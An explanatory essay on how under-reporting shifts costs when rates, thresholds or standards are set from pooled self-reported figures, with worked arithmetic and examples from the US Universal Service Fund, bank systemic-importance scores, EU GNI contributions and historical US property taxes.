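# How under-reporting shifts costs when rates and thresholds are set from pooled self-reports

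## What it means to set a shared rate from self-reported figures

Much regulation relies on figures that regulated parties report about themselves, such as a shop's sales, a factory's emissions or a bank's assets. Usually each figure matters only to the party that reports it and the authority that receives it. Under some rules, however, the authority adds or averages everyone's figures and uses the result to set a rate, threshold or standard for all of them. One party's false figure then changes what the others owe or must do.

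Suppose a district needs to raise 40 from four property owners and lets them declare what their property is worth. Each declares 100. The district divides 40 by 400, gets a rate of 10%, and bills each owner 10. Now one owner, whose property is still worth 100, declares 50. The declared total falls to 350, the rate becomes 40/350, or about 11.4%, and the three owners who told the truth pay 11.43 each. The district still collects its 40, so the under-reporting doesn't show up in its accounts.

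A *reporter* is any party that supplies its own figure to the authority, such as a taxpayer, a plant, a bank, or an AI developer. *Pooled self-reports are* the reporters' figures used together in one shared calculation, and the *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns them into one number. The district uses a sum; other authorities use a mean or a median. The additional 1.43 on each honest owner's bill is a *burden shift*, the extra charge or duty that falls on honest reporters because another reporter's figure was false.

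### Three designs

The district's charge is a *fixed-sum levy*, meaning that it must raise a set total, and the rate is that total divided by the sum of the reported figures. A much larger levy of this kind pays for the US Universal Service Fund, which supports rural networks and gives discounts to low-income households, schools and healthcare centres. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), sets out the calculation in *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026). The fund needed $2.003 billion for the quarter, and carriers had projected $7.222 billion of interstate and international revenue. The FCC subtracted the expected contributions from that revenue, took 1% off the remainder for unpaid bills, and divided the $2.003 billion by the resulting $5.167 billion. Rounded up, this gave a headline rate of 38.8%.

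The fund's legal basis is in dispute. Clement (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, held in October that the FCC had no authority to create the company that collects the carriers' figures, and vacated the rate for the last quarter of 2025. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision, according to Neenan (2026) in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, and the FCC still announced the next rate in November. The ruling concerns who may calculate the rate and doesn't change how it is calculated.

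A *pooled threshold* is a cut-off that the authority computes from the reports to decide who bears a duty. Bank supervisors use one to list global systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital because their failure could damage the world financial system. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international standards agreed by central banks and supervisors, contains the rules. Each bank in a large sample reports 13 indicators, including measures of size, complexity and cross-border activity. Supervisors divide the bank's figure on each indicator by the sample total and take a weighted average of the results. A bank that scores at least 130 basis points (1.3%) goes on the list, and supervisors can add others by judgment.

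The cut-off of 130 has stayed the same since the end of 2012, but it represents a share of a total that the banks themselves report. If size were the only indicator, the cut-off for the end of 2024 would have been 1.3% of €112,282 billion, or about €1,460 billion of exposures. A false report that took €1,000 billion out of the total would have lowered the cut-off by €13 billion for every bank in the sample. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* (2025) states that a correction to one bank's data affects the scores of all of them. Further cut-offs above 130 determine how much extra capital a listed bank must hold. BNP Paribas crossed one of these on the 2026 list of 29 banks, and its requirement rose from 1.5% to 2%, Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*.

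A *pooled standard* is a performance level that the authority computes from the reports and that every reporter must meet. For many toxic air pollutants, for example, the US Clean Air Act bars the Environmental Protection Agency from setting a limit for existing plants that is looser than the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, and much of the agency's data comes from the plants. Under-reporting here shifts a duty directly and money only indirectly. If the standard for four plants is the average of the cleanest two, and those two emit 10 and 12 units per tonne of output, the standard is 11. If the plant at 12 reports 8, the standard drops to 9, and the honest plant at 10, which had been within the limit, now breaches it.

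### What a preset rate or an outside measurement changes

Under a *fixed-rate tax*, the authority sets the rate in advance. If the district had set the rate at 10%, the owner who declared 50 would have paid 5, the other three would still have paid 10 each, and the treasury would have received 35. The treasury would therefore have borne the loss from the false declaration, instead of the neighbours.

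Lawmakers can miss the difference between setting a rate and setting a total. In *Dennehy v. Dept. of Rev*, an Oregon Supreme Court decision on property tax, Linde (1988) remarked that Oregon had copied a constitutional provision from California, apparently without considering that California taxing bodies levied a rate while Oregon's levied a total. In Oregon at that time, each county, city or special district told the assessor how much money it needed, and the assessor divided that amount by the value of the taxable property. Linde gives the example of a $1 million levy on property worth $90 million, which comes to $11.11 per $1,000 of value. If the assessor had undervalued one house, the California system would have collected less revenue, while the Oregon system would have raised everyone else's tax.

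The distinction between an ordinary tax and a fixed-sum levy is not always sharp. A government that loses revenue to under-reporting may raise its tax rate the following year, and a tax whose rate changes every year to meet a revenue target is in effect a fixed-sum levy with a delay. But the government still has to decide to raise the rate, and it could borrow or cut spending instead. Under a fixed-sum levy, the loss passes to the other payers without a separate decision, as soon as the authority calculates the rate.

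The Oregon case also differs from the imaginary district in that the county assessor, rather than the owners, valued the property. When an independent party measures every figure, owners have no report to falsify, even though the levy still has a fixed total. Bills can still shift between owners, however. The Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Property assessment understanding property valuation and shifting tax burdens* explains that uneven changes in valuation can raise some people's taxes in a year when the levy itself does not change. A fixed total is therefore enough to make each owner's bill depend on the value of other people's property, and self-reporting lets an owner exploit that dependence.

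### Four ways a reported base can shrink

A falling total is poor evidence of dishonesty. If the district sees the fourth owner's figure drop from 100 to 50, the owner may have lied. The owner may also have switched between two permitted valuation methods, one based on recent sales and the other on rental income, or lost half the building in a fire. The rate rises to 11.4% in every case, and the other three owners' bills are the same whichever explanation is true. If the fourth owner never registers with the district, the declared total is 300 and the rate is 13.3%.

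The district should respond differently to each case. A false report calls for an audit and a penalty. If an owner used a lawful but favourable accounting method, the district can change the method but has no grounds to punish anyone who used the old one. A real fall in value needs no correction, because the levy is meant to charge owners less when they have less. The district must first find an unregistered owner, who may be cheating, exempt or unaware of the rule. Other owners pay more in all these cases, but the term "burden shift" applies only where a figure is false. It seems fair to count a deliberate failure to register as a false report of zero.

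The telephone charge shows how much a real fall in revenue can raise a rate. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2026, the reported revenue base fell from $7.222 billion to $6.910 billion, the latter figure from USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026). (USAC, the Universal Service Administrative Company, is the non-profit corporation at issue in the court case.) The rate rose from 38.8% to 42.0%, as USAC (2026) announced in September, and the rate for the first quarter of 2027 is 48.3%, which Neenan describes as the third record in a row. Putting the fourth-quarter base into the third-quarter formula, with the fund's needs unchanged, gives 41.3%, so the smaller base alone accounts for most of the rise to 42.0%. This could have happened without any carrier lying, because Americans have for years been moving from ordinary telephone calls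 to internet services whose revenue lies outside the base. But nobody could tell from the totals whether some carriers had also understated their revenue.

Accounting choices are harder to judge. A carrier that sells calls and internet access for one monthly price has to split that price between the two, and only the call portion counts towards the fund. More than one split is defensible, and the carrier has an incentive to choose one that assigns less to calls. An outsider can dispute the carrier's method without showing that the carrier lied.

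Bank supervisors have run into a practice that fits none of the four descriptions well. Their indicators have mostly been year-end values, so a bank can shrink its positions in late December, report them accurately, and build them up again in January. The fall in activity is real, though it may last only a few days. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee found sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives, and attributed about half of the contractions it observed to this behaviour. The Committee has proposed that banks report averages over the year instead, according to Finadium, a research firm that covers securities markets. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal does not rest on robust evidence. They represent the firms that would have to change their reporting, but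 their doubt has some basis, because banks also have other reasons to cut positions in December and separating the motives requires a statistical estimate. Whatever the motive, the cuts lower the sample total and raise the other banks' scores.

USAC (2026) requires every telecommunications provider to file a return each year, and all but the smallest must also file quarterly projections. For the fourth quarter of 2026, 3,191 contributors filed projections. Another 199 should have filed but had not, so USAC estimated their figures from earlier submissions to keep the missing filings from raising the rate for everyone else. This method works only for companies that have filed before. If a provider has never filed, USAC has no earlier figure to use and cannot see that the provider is missing from the base.

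### Why authorities ask anyway

An authority could avoid most of this by measuring everything itself, as the Oregon assessors did. But houses are unusually easy to measure because they don't move, an assessor can see them from the street, and similar houses sell on the open market. It would be harder to send inspectors into more than 3,000 telecoms companies four times a year to separate interstate revenue from the rest, and the cost would come out of the same fund.

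Often the reporter is also the only party that knows the figure. One of the 13 bank indicators is the value of "Level 3" assets, which by definition lack observable market inputs for their main valuation, so even the bank relies on its own models. A supervisor can check the model and question the assumptions, but must start from the bank's number.

Confidentiality also matters, because a breakdown of revenue by service is valuable to competitors, and firms share it more readily if the authority keeps it private. USAC passes aggregated revenue to the FCC for the rate calculation. Bank supervisors disclose more. The Basel Committee (2025) published each bank's individual indicators along with the totals. Secrecy is therefore at least partly a choice, and it disadvantages honest reporters, because a carrier that sees only the total cannot tell whose figure looks too low.

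These authorities all check the reports to some degree. Supervisors review the quality of the bank data every summer. Carriers that project their revenue each quarter must file their actual revenue the following April, and USAC then collects or refunds the difference. This settlement works well for bad forecasts, but on its own it does little about a carrier that understates both figures, because it compares one self-report with another.

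AI developers' figures raise the same question for similar reasons. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for how powerful the model is. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The developer knows which chips ran, for how long and at what load. Outsiders can estimate the total with a wide margin of error, and the records that would narrow the margin are commercially sensitive. Capability is even harder for outsiders to check, because a model's test score depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the tester allows. Two honest testers can get different results from the same model, so a developer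 has plenty of room to choose a favourable method without saying anything false.

The statute fixes the threshold of 10^26 operations in advance rather than calculating it from pooled reports. A developer that understates its compute may escape its own duties, but the threshold stays the same for everyone else. Under-reporting also affects other developers when a state divides the cost of oversight among the companies it covers, as New York has enacted. The same is true when a regulator sets the threshold at some multiple of what the leading developers report, though for now that is mostly a proposal.

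## How one under-report raises everyone else's charge

Let T be the total the district must raise, x an owner's true value, r the value that owner reports, and R the sum of all reports. The district sets the rate at t = T/R and charges each owner t·r = T·r/R. The true value x doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the bill only if the owner reports it or somebody checks.

The bills always sum to T, whatever the owners report, so any amount one owner saves is added to the others' bills. When the fourth owner declares 50 instead of 100, its bill falls from 10 to 5.71, and the other three each pay 1.43 more to cover the 4.29 it saves. Since they all face the same new rate, they share this cost in proportion to what they report, and an honest owner with twice as much property would pay twice as much of it.

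The European Union has a levy of this kind, with states as the reporters. Customs duties, a VAT-based charge and some smaller items cover part of the EU budget, and the member states pay the rest in proportion to their gross national income (GNI), roughly what their residents earn in a year. Each state's own statisticians supply the figure. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Getting the Gross National Income (GNI) data right* (2013), these GNI-based contributions came to €98 billion in 2012, or 70% of EU revenue. The auditors explain that when one state's GNI figure is too low, the other states pay more. They examined 19 components of GNI across five states. Correcting the errors they could quantify would have changed those states' annual contributions by between −1.1% and +0.4%.

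### What hiding one more unit saves

Suppose an owner hides one more unit of value. At an unchanged rate it would save t. But the reported total R also falls by one unit, which raises the rate by about t/R, and the owner pays that increase on all the r units it still reports. This costs it t·r/R. If s stands for the owner's share of the reported total, r/R, the net saving is

t − t·s = t(1 − s).

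Differentiating T·r/R with respect to r while holding the other reports constant gives the same answer, T(R − r)/R² = t(1 − s).

With four equal and honest owners, t is 0.10 and s is a quarter, so the first hidden unit saves 0.075. Under a fixed-rate tax of 10% it would save 0.10. The difference arises because the lie raises the liar's own rate along with everyone else's. An owner with 90% of the property in the district would save only 0.01 on the first unit, since it would pay most of the increase itself. (A *leave-one-out rule*, which computes each reporter's rate from the other reporters' figures only, would remove this brake.)

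Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty on each hidden unit. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* gives a simple condition for a fixed-rate tax, based on a model he and Allingham published in 1972: a taxpayer who cares only about money will hide some income if the tax rate exceeds the expected penalty. For the first unit hidden from a fixed-sum levy, t(1 − s) replaces the tax rate. If the penalty is 20% of the hidden amount, evading a 10% tax pays when the chance of discovery is below 50%, while hiding one unit from the four-owner levy pays only when the chance is below 37.5%.

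That gap may not matter much in practice. Sandmo puts realistic audit frequencies well below 10%, and at that level either charge would tempt the owner to under-report. He also explains why more people comply than the condition predicts. Taxpayers may overestimate the chance of discovery, employers report most wages directly to the tax office, and some people would feel guilty about evading. So the factor (1 − s) is likely to change behaviour mainly where checks are frequent or where one reporter has a very large share.

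The EU levy shows the same effect in reverse when a state corrects its figure upwards. In 2014 the EU settled a backlog of corrections that for most states reached back to 2002. According to provisional figures in the European Commission's *Information note for Member States on VAT and GNI balances* (2014), the UK owed a further €3,616.5 million. All the states' corrections came to a net €9,527.8 million, and the Commission planned to return this, along with €420 million of extra customs revenue, by lowering every state's contribution. The UK's share of the reduction was €1,491.2 million, or about 15%, which left it with a net bill of €2,125.3 million. It therefore got back roughly €540 million of its own €3.6 billion, and the rest of its share came from other states' corrections and the customs revenue.

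*An appalling way to behave* (Núñez Ferrer and Gros, 2014) traces the UK's bill to a finding by the British statistical office that national income in 2012 was almost 4% higher than previously estimated, with similar revisions for earlier years. Nobody had shown that the UK lied about its income. A question-and-answer sheet on WiredGov, *Revision of Member States' GNI Contribution* (2014), says only that some states had consistently reported figures that were too low. The EU's budget commissioner argued that if the UK had paid too little, other countries had paid too much and had to get their money back, according to Agence Europe.

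### Four reporters and a hundred

If the district instead has 100 owners and raises 1,000, an honest owner with property worth 100 still pays 10. If one owner declares 50, the reported total falls from 10,000 to 9,950 and the rate rises from 10% to 10.05%. The liar saves 4.97, and each of the other 99 pays 0.05 more.

If n equal owners would each owe b when all report honestly, and one of them hides a fraction h of its value, that owner saves b·h·(n − 1)/(n − h). Each of the others pays an extra b·h/(n − h). The table shows what happens when one owner hides half.

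| Number of owners | The liar saves | Each honest owner pays extra | Increase in an honest bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 4.29 | 1.43 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.74 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 100 | 4.97 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Under a fixed-rate tax, the same lie would save 5 regardless of the number of owners. Under a levy on 100 owners, it saves almost as much, because each owner's report barely affects the rate. With fewer owners, the liar saves less, but each honest owner loses much more. Going from 100 owners to four cuts the liar's saving by about 14% and multiplies the harm to each honest owner by 28.

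### Why larger lies pay better

Each further unit that an owner hides saves it more than the last, because the rate it avoids is higher and its share s is smaller, so it pays less of the increase it causes. When the other three owners report 300 in total, hiding h units saves an average of 30/(400 − h) per unit, which is 0.075 for a single unit, 0.086 for 50 and 0.10 for all 100. An owner who hides everything saves its whole bill of 10, as it would under a 10% tax, because it has no reported value left on which to pay the higher rate.

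A penalty that deters small lies can therefore fail to deter large ones. Suppose the district discovers 40% of lies and charges 0.20 for each hidden unit. The expected penalty is then 0.08 per unit.

| Units hidden | Saving on the levy | Expected penalty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.08 | −0.005 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 4.29 | 4.00 | +0.29 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 8.00 | +2.00 |

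Under a 10% tax with the same penalty, all of these lies would be profitable on average, including the smallest. Under the levy, an owner can expect to gain only by hiding more than 25 units. In Sandmo's model, a person's dislike of risk affects how much they hide but not whether they hide anything, because they can always keep a favourable gamble small. Under the levy, small gambles are unfavourable, so caution can also determine whether an owner hides anything. An owner that hides 50 units gains 4.29 if it isn't caught and loses 5.71 if it is, for an average gain of 0.29, and a cautious owner might well refuse that gamble.

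Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, reach a similar all-or-nothing result with a different penalty. In their example, households with solar panels share the cost of the electricity grid in proportion to the consumption they report. In the basic version, all households consume the same amount, and in each period the grid company sees a household's true consumption with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. A household whose consumption is seen must report the truth for that period. The company charges a penalty whenever a household's report differs from its previous one, so a household that reported zero last period and must report the truth this period pays a penalty for the change. Wu and colleagues prove that a household never does best by reporting a figure between zero and the truth.

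The all-or-nothing pattern depends on the penalty growing in proportion to the size of the under-report. In practice, an owner who declared a house worthless would be inspected sooner than one who under-reported its value by 20%. If the chance of discovery rises steeply enough with the size of the under-report, a moderate under-report can be the most profitable, or none may be profitable.

### When one lie encourages another

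When one owner under-reports, the reported total falls, which changes an honest neighbour's temptation to do the same in two opposite ways. The rate t rises, so each unit the neighbour hides would save it more. But its share s also rises, so it would pay more of any further rate increase it caused. Let r be the neighbour's report and O the sum of the other owners' reports. The saving on the first hidden unit is T·O/(O + r)², and its derivative with respect to O is T(r − O)/(O + r)³. This is negative when the neighbour's share is below half (r < O), so its temptation rises as the others report less. If its share is above half, its temptation falls.

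With four equal owners, one owner's under-report can be enough to give another a reason to under-report. When everyone reports honestly, hiding one unit saves an owner 0.075, which is less than the expected penalty of 0.08. If one neighbour declares 50, hiding that unit saves 0.082, which is more than the penalty. If all three neighbours declare 50, it saves 0.096. In the district of 100 owners, one neighbour's lie barely changes the saving, but if the other 99 all declare half, the saving on the first unit rises from 0.099 to 0.194.

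A dominant owner, by contrast, saves less by hiding a small amount when the others under-report. Suppose an owner has property worth 300 in a district where the others have 100 between them. Hiding its first unit saves 0.025 if the others report honestly, but only 0.016 if they halve their reports. However, their under-reporting also raises its honest bill from 30 to 34.29, and it would save that whole amount by hiding everything. The half-share rule applies only to the first hidden unit, and total concealment becomes more tempting for an owner of any size when the others under-report.

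This can leave a district with two stable outcomes under the same penalty. Suppose the expected penalty rises to 0.12 per unit, and the district divides the 40 equally if all four owners declare nothing. If the other three are honest, an owner who hides everything saves 10 but expects to pay a penalty of 12, so it tells the truth. If the other three declare nothing, an owner who tells the truth pays the entire 40, while declaring nothing would cost it an expected 22 (a share of 10 plus the penalty of 12). Each owner therefore does best by doing what it expects the others to do. The expected penalty would have to exceed 0.30 per unit to make honesty the better choice in both cases.

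Wu and colleagues find the same gap in their model. When the other households are honest, the penalty needed to keep a household honest is the same as under a fixed-rate charge set at the honest rate, so sharing the cost doesn't by itself require a higher penalty. Making honesty each household's best choice whatever the others do does require a higher one. With 20 households and a one-in-three chance of being seen in each period, that penalty is about three times as high. With two households it is no higher, because lying saves each of them half the cost whether or not the other lies.

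Evasion can also spread under ordinary taxes, but by a different route. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, describe a "congestion" effect, in which a tax office with a limited budget can audit only so many people, so each person's chance of an audit depends on what the others do. Papp and Takats add that cheats take longer to audit than honest taxpayers because the office has to prosecute them. Evaders may therefore lower one another's risk under a fixed-rate tax, and under a fixed-sum levy they can also raise the reward for evading, even if the chance of an audit stays the same.

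### When everyone under-reports alike

If all four owners declare 50, the reported total is 200, the rate is 20% and each owner still pays 10. Charges also stay the same for owners of different sizes if they all hide the same proportion, because every report and the total R are multiplied by the same fraction, so each owner's share of R doesn't change.

No owner gains from this, and each now risks a penalty. With an expected penalty of 0.08 per unit, each of the four pays 10 and can expect to lose another 4. All four would be better off if everyone told the truth, but none wants to go first, because an owner who alone went back to declaring 100 would be counted as having two-fifths of all the property and would pay 16. Relative to what they would pay if everyone were honest, a newcomer who didn't know the local custom would fare worst. A fifth owner who honestly declared 100 would pay 13.33,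 against 8 if all five were honest.

The 2014 corrections came close to this situation. Germany, like the UK, owed more for past years, €1,359 million in the European Commission's provisional figures. But its share of the general reduction was €2,138.2 million, so it ended up €779.2 million better off. France also owed more for past years and came out about €1 billion ahead. Each state's net position depended on the size of its correction relative to everyone else's.

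Even when the bills are correct, the underlying figures are wrong, and authorities often use them for other purposes. The European Court of Auditors notes that national income data also help determine how much regional funding each state receives and whether its budget deficit breaks EU rules. If every state understated its national income by the same percentage, their contributions could stay the same while every deficit looked larger relative to the economy.

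A cap on the rate would also stop the errors from cancelling out. If the district could charge no more than 12%, it would collect only 24 from four owners who each declared 50, and each owner would pay 6. Once the rate reaches the cap, the levy works like a fixed-rate tax and the district bears the loss. Núñez Ferrer and Gros put the EU's rate at about 1% and mention a cap of 1.2%.

### Whether pooling makes lying more attractive

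Pooling can reduce what a liar saves by under-reporting. Under a fixed-rate tax, the treasury bears the whole cost of an under-report, while under a fixed-sum levy the liar bears part of it through its own higher rate and the other payers cover the rest. When both charges start at 10% and the other three owners are honest, declaring 50 saves 5 under the tax and 4.29 under the levy. So even if people are readier to cheat when someone else bears the cost, it doesn't follow that a pooled levy invites more cheating than an ordinary tax.

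The comparison changes when the other owners lie, because their lies raise the levy's rate but not the tax rate. If the other three each declare 50, the fourth saves 6 by also declaring 50, compared with 5 under the tax. A lie of this size saves more under the levy than under the tax once the others have hidden about a quarter of their combined value. So pooling weakens the incentive to lie when people expect each other to be honest, but can strengthen it when they don't.

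These calculations hold the expected penalty constant, but pooling may change it too. A treasury that loses money to evasion has a direct reason to look for it, while the district gets its 40 either way. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission took until January 2012 to finish verifying income data that went back to 2002. This is only weak evidence that a collector with little at stake is slow to check, because the auditors blame the delay on a heavy workload and a committee that met about three times a year. The other payers do have money at stake, but with 100 owners, each would recover only 0.05 by exposing a neighbour who had hidden half.

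## Fixed-sum levies in practice: property tax, telephone charges and packaging fees

American states used fixed-sum levies long before the telephone charge existed. A legislature set the total to be raised from property owners and divided it among the counties in proportion to the value of their taxable property. (Some legislatures set a rate instead, which made the levy a fixed-rate tax.) For most property, the state relied on totals reported by each county's own assessors.

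### Counties that assessed low

Purdy (1904), in *Municipal Taxation*, complained that local assessors undervalued property to reduce the share of the state's revenue that their counties had to contribute. Under this competitive undervaluation, each county gains by assessing lower than the others. Purdy was secretary of the New York Tax Reform Association, which was campaigning to replace the system, but the incentive he described follows from the arithmetic.

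Suppose a state needs $1 million from ten counties, each with property worth $100 million. If all ten assess at full value, each pays $100,000. If one assesses at 60% of full value, its bill falls to $62,500 and the other nine each pay about $4,200 more. As with the four owners, if all ten assess at 60%, each pays $100,000 again. If one county then returned to full value alone, it would pay $156,250.

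A county could undervalue its property without harming its own budget, because local taxes were often fixed-sum levies too. In Washington State, for example, counties, cities and towns voted taxes in specific sums, according to *The State Tax System of Washington* (Custis, 1916). If a county cuts every valuation to 60% and still needs to raise the same sum, its local rate rises by two-thirds and every local bill stays the same, while owners pay less toward the state levy. The county would lose out only if state law capped its local rate or tied its borrowing to its assessed value.

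The assessors also answered to the people who gained from low valuations. Custis writes that elected county officials largely ran Washington's property tax, under state supervision. An assessor who raised valuations to the legal level before other counties did would have raised his own voters' taxes.

The law generally required assessors to use full, market or cash value, but Purdy says they usually disobeyed. The *assessment ratio*, assessed value divided by market value, measures how far they departed from this standard. John Golding, a New York property dealer whom Purdy quotes, recalled that people had supposed the city's ratio to be 60%, while individual properties ranged from about 30% to 80%. If his impressions are roughly right, one owner could have paid more than two and a half times as much tax as another whose building was worth the same.

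The system's best-known critic was E. R. A. Seligman, an economist at Columbia University, whose *Essays in Taxation* Custis recommends as careful and thorough. Seligman objected that assessments were not uniform and that much personal property escaped the tax altogether. He also thought the tax encouraged dishonesty, fell hardest on people with modest means and sometimes taxed the same wealth twice. His objection to uneven assessments covers the county problem, since dividing a state tax by local valuations rewards a locality for valuing property lower than its neighbours do. His objection about personal property concerns reporting by individual owners.

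### Ohio's sworn lists

An assessor can look at a house but not at a bank balance, so states asked owners to list their own *personal property*, which included movable goods and financial assets such as deposits, stocks and bonds. Ohio's rules were especially strict. Purdy reports that every citizen had to list all their property in detail under oath, and that anyone who refused had 50% added. From the 1880s, counties could also pay informers 20% of any tax they helped recover, or 25% in the counties containing Cincinnati and Cleveland.

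E. A. Angell, a member of Ohio's tax commission, compared these lists with bank records in an 1898 article that Purdy quotes. Cleveland's banks held about $70 million in 1896, and owners there declared $1.74 million, or 2.5%. In the state's five city counties, banks held $135 million to $140 million and owners declared about $5 million, less than 4%. In the rest of the state, owners declared $29 million out of perhaps $60 million, nearly half. Angell's figures are round, and the regional ones add up to slightly more than his total for the state.

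If Ohio had raised a fixed sum from bank deposits alone, the five city counties would have held about 70% of the money and paid about 15% of the levy. The real tax also covered land and buildings, which provided at least three-quarters of all local revenue by Purdy's estimate, so the actual shift was proportionally much smaller. The tax commission that Governor William McKinley appointed in 1893 said the shift fell on farmers, whose property was visible, on the scrupulously honest, and on trustees and executors, whose accounts were open to the public. It called the system "a school of perjury". All four members had favoured keeping the tax on personal property when they were appointed, which makes their verdict more persuasive than Purdy's.

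Some of the gap may have been lawful, because part of the money in Cleveland's banks could have belonged to people who lived elsewhere or to organizations that paid no tax. But it's hard to see how such deposits could account for more than 97% of the total.

The trend over time is weaker evidence. In Hamilton County, which contains Cincinnati, owners declared $17.5 million of intangible property in 1866 and $5.4 million in 1896, although the city's population had more than doubled since 1860. Prices fell over the same period, and the commission believed the tax drove capital out of the state. Falling prices and departing capital would both have reduced the declared total without any additional lying.

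Purdy blames the strict listing law and the informers for the continuing decline. That may overstate their effect, but the penalties had an obvious weakness. The 50% addition applied to people who refused to file, so an owner could avoid it by swearing to a low figure. The informers mostly looked for foreign stocks and bonds. In the terms of the four-owner example, an owner who declared 3% had much less to fear in Ohio than one who declared nothing.

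### Boards of equalization

States used *boards of equalization* to try to stop counties from gaining by assessing property low. The boards corrected each county's total before dividing the levy. If a county reported $60 million and the board found that it assessed at 60% of market value, the board divided by 0.6 and used $100 million. Had the same county assessed at 40%, it would have reported $40 million, which the board would also have corrected to $100 million. The county's choice of ratio therefore doesn't affect its bill if the board measures the ratio accurately.

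A timid or poorly informed board leaves part of the incentive to under-assess in place. If it closes only half the gap, it values the county's property at $80 million, and the county pays about $81,600 instead of $100,000. This saving of about $18,400 is roughly half of what the county would have saved with no board. The county could then regain some of the other half by assessing lower still.

Even an accurate board can't fix uneven assessments within a county, because it applies one correction to the county's total. Suppose two houses are worth $100 each, but one is assessed at $80 and the other at $30, the extremes Golding described. Together they are assessed at 55% of their value. Dividing each assessment by 0.55 gives $145 and $55, which add up to the correct total of $200, but the first owner still pays more than two and a half times as much tax as the second.

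Competitive undervaluation persisted despite equalization. In 1904 Purdy still described it as the usual result of a state tax on local assessments. Equalization boards at that time had little independent information about market values. Ronald Welch, who had worked for California's equalization board, recounts the growth of state supervision in a 1975 foreword to *The Role of the States in Strengthening the Property Tax* (1963), a report by the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (ACIR). Wisconsin created the first state tax agency with strong supervisory powers in 1899, and the Census Bureau first reported assessment levels across the states in its 1957 census of governments. By 1975 nearly all states required their tax departments to compare local assessments with legal values.

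Welch was certain that property tax administration had greatly improved, but thought it impossible to say how much each of these events had contributed. Some states used the ratios only to distribute school aid, where a district that looks poorer can receive more money and so has another reason to assess low. Few states used them to help overassessed owners. Welch explained that such owners seldom complained because someone whose house is assessed at or below its legal value has no obvious grievance. They learn that they are overpaying only if they find out that everyone else's property is assessed at a smaller share of its value.

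Purdy preferred to stop basing the state levy on assessed values. Several states had instead funded themselves through special taxes at fixed rates. This removes the transfer between counties, but he objected that the revenue was too high in some years and too low in others. His association proposed dividing the state's bill among counties in proportion to the tax that each county and its local bodies raised for themselves. If they raised 1% of all local revenue, the county would pay 1% of the state's bill.

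Purdy's plan replaces the incentive to understate land values with an incentive to cut local taxes. In New York, state expenses were about 15% of local ones. If the state had raised all of that under the plan, a small county would have saved nearly 15 cents on its state bill for every dollar it cut from local taxes. Purdy welcomed this pressure to economise. A county's tax receipts are also harder to understate than the value of its land, so the incentive would have affected mainly actual spending. Oregon adopted a version in 1901 that counted only the county government's revenue, not that of other taxing districts inside the county. Purdy reported that this would shift costs from rich counties to poor ones. No county had to falsify anything, because the legislature's definition of the base left out much of what the rich counties raised.

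### How the telephone charge works for one carrier

The Universal Service charge has a more complicated formula than the state property levy, but most of the complications cancel out. Carriers usually pass the charge on to customers as a line on their bills, and those payments count as carrier revenue. To avoid levying the charge on itself, the FCC subtracts expected contributions from total revenue before it calculates the headline rate. USAC then takes a "circularity discount" off each carrier's bill.

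Let N be the amount the fund needs, R the total projected revenue and r one carrier's revenue. Ignoring rounding, the headline rate is N/[0.99(R − N)] and the discount is N/R. The carrier pays

(1 − N/R) × N/[0.99(R − N)] × r = N·r/(0.99R).

This is the district's formula, T·r/R, with about 1% added to cover unpaid bills. In the third quarter of 2026, the headline rate was 38.8%, but by the FCC's figures a carrier paid about 28 cents for each dollar it reported. A small carrier that left a dollar unreported would therefore have saved nearly 28 cents rather than 39.

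Customers see the higher figure on their bills. If a carrier sells $100 of interstate calls and adds $38.80 for the fund, it reports $138.80 of revenue and owes about $38.90, so it roughly breaks even. A carrier that under-reported its revenue to USAC could bill customers the full surcharge and keep the difference, or charge them less and undercut its competitors. Either way, the other carriers' rate would rise, and their customers would probably pay most of the increase.

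The subtraction also makes the headline rate more sensitive to reported revenue than the underlying charge is. At the third-quarter figures, a 1% fall in reported revenue raises what a carrier pays per reported dollar by about 1% and the headline rate by about 1.4%.

### Why the telephone rate rose

The rate jumped from 18.8% to 24.4%, then a record, in the third quarter of 2019, according to JD Supra's *USF Tracker* (2019). It has not risen steadily in more recent years. USAC's *Contribution Factors* shows that it fell from 32.6% to 29.0% in the spring of 2023, climbed to 38.1% by the end of 2025 and slipped to 37.0% in the second quarter of 2026. USAC's *Announcements* (2026) gives the next two quarterly rates as 38.8% and 42.0%, and the rate for the first quarter of 2027 is 48.3%.

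Revenue and spending figures help explain the recent part of the rise. The first two rows below come from the FCC's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) and *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025). The requirement for the fourth quarter of 2026 is inferred from the announced rate.

| Quarter | Projected revenue | Amount the fund needs | Headline rate | Charge per reported dollar |
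|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $7.87 billion | $2.15 billion | 38.1% | 27.6 cents |
| Q1 2026 | $7.60 billion | $2.06 billion | 37.6% | 27.4 cents |
| Q3 2026 | $7.22 billion | $2.00 billion | 38.8% | 28.0 cents |
| Q4 2026 | $6.91 billion | about $2.03 billion | 42.0% | 29.7 cents |

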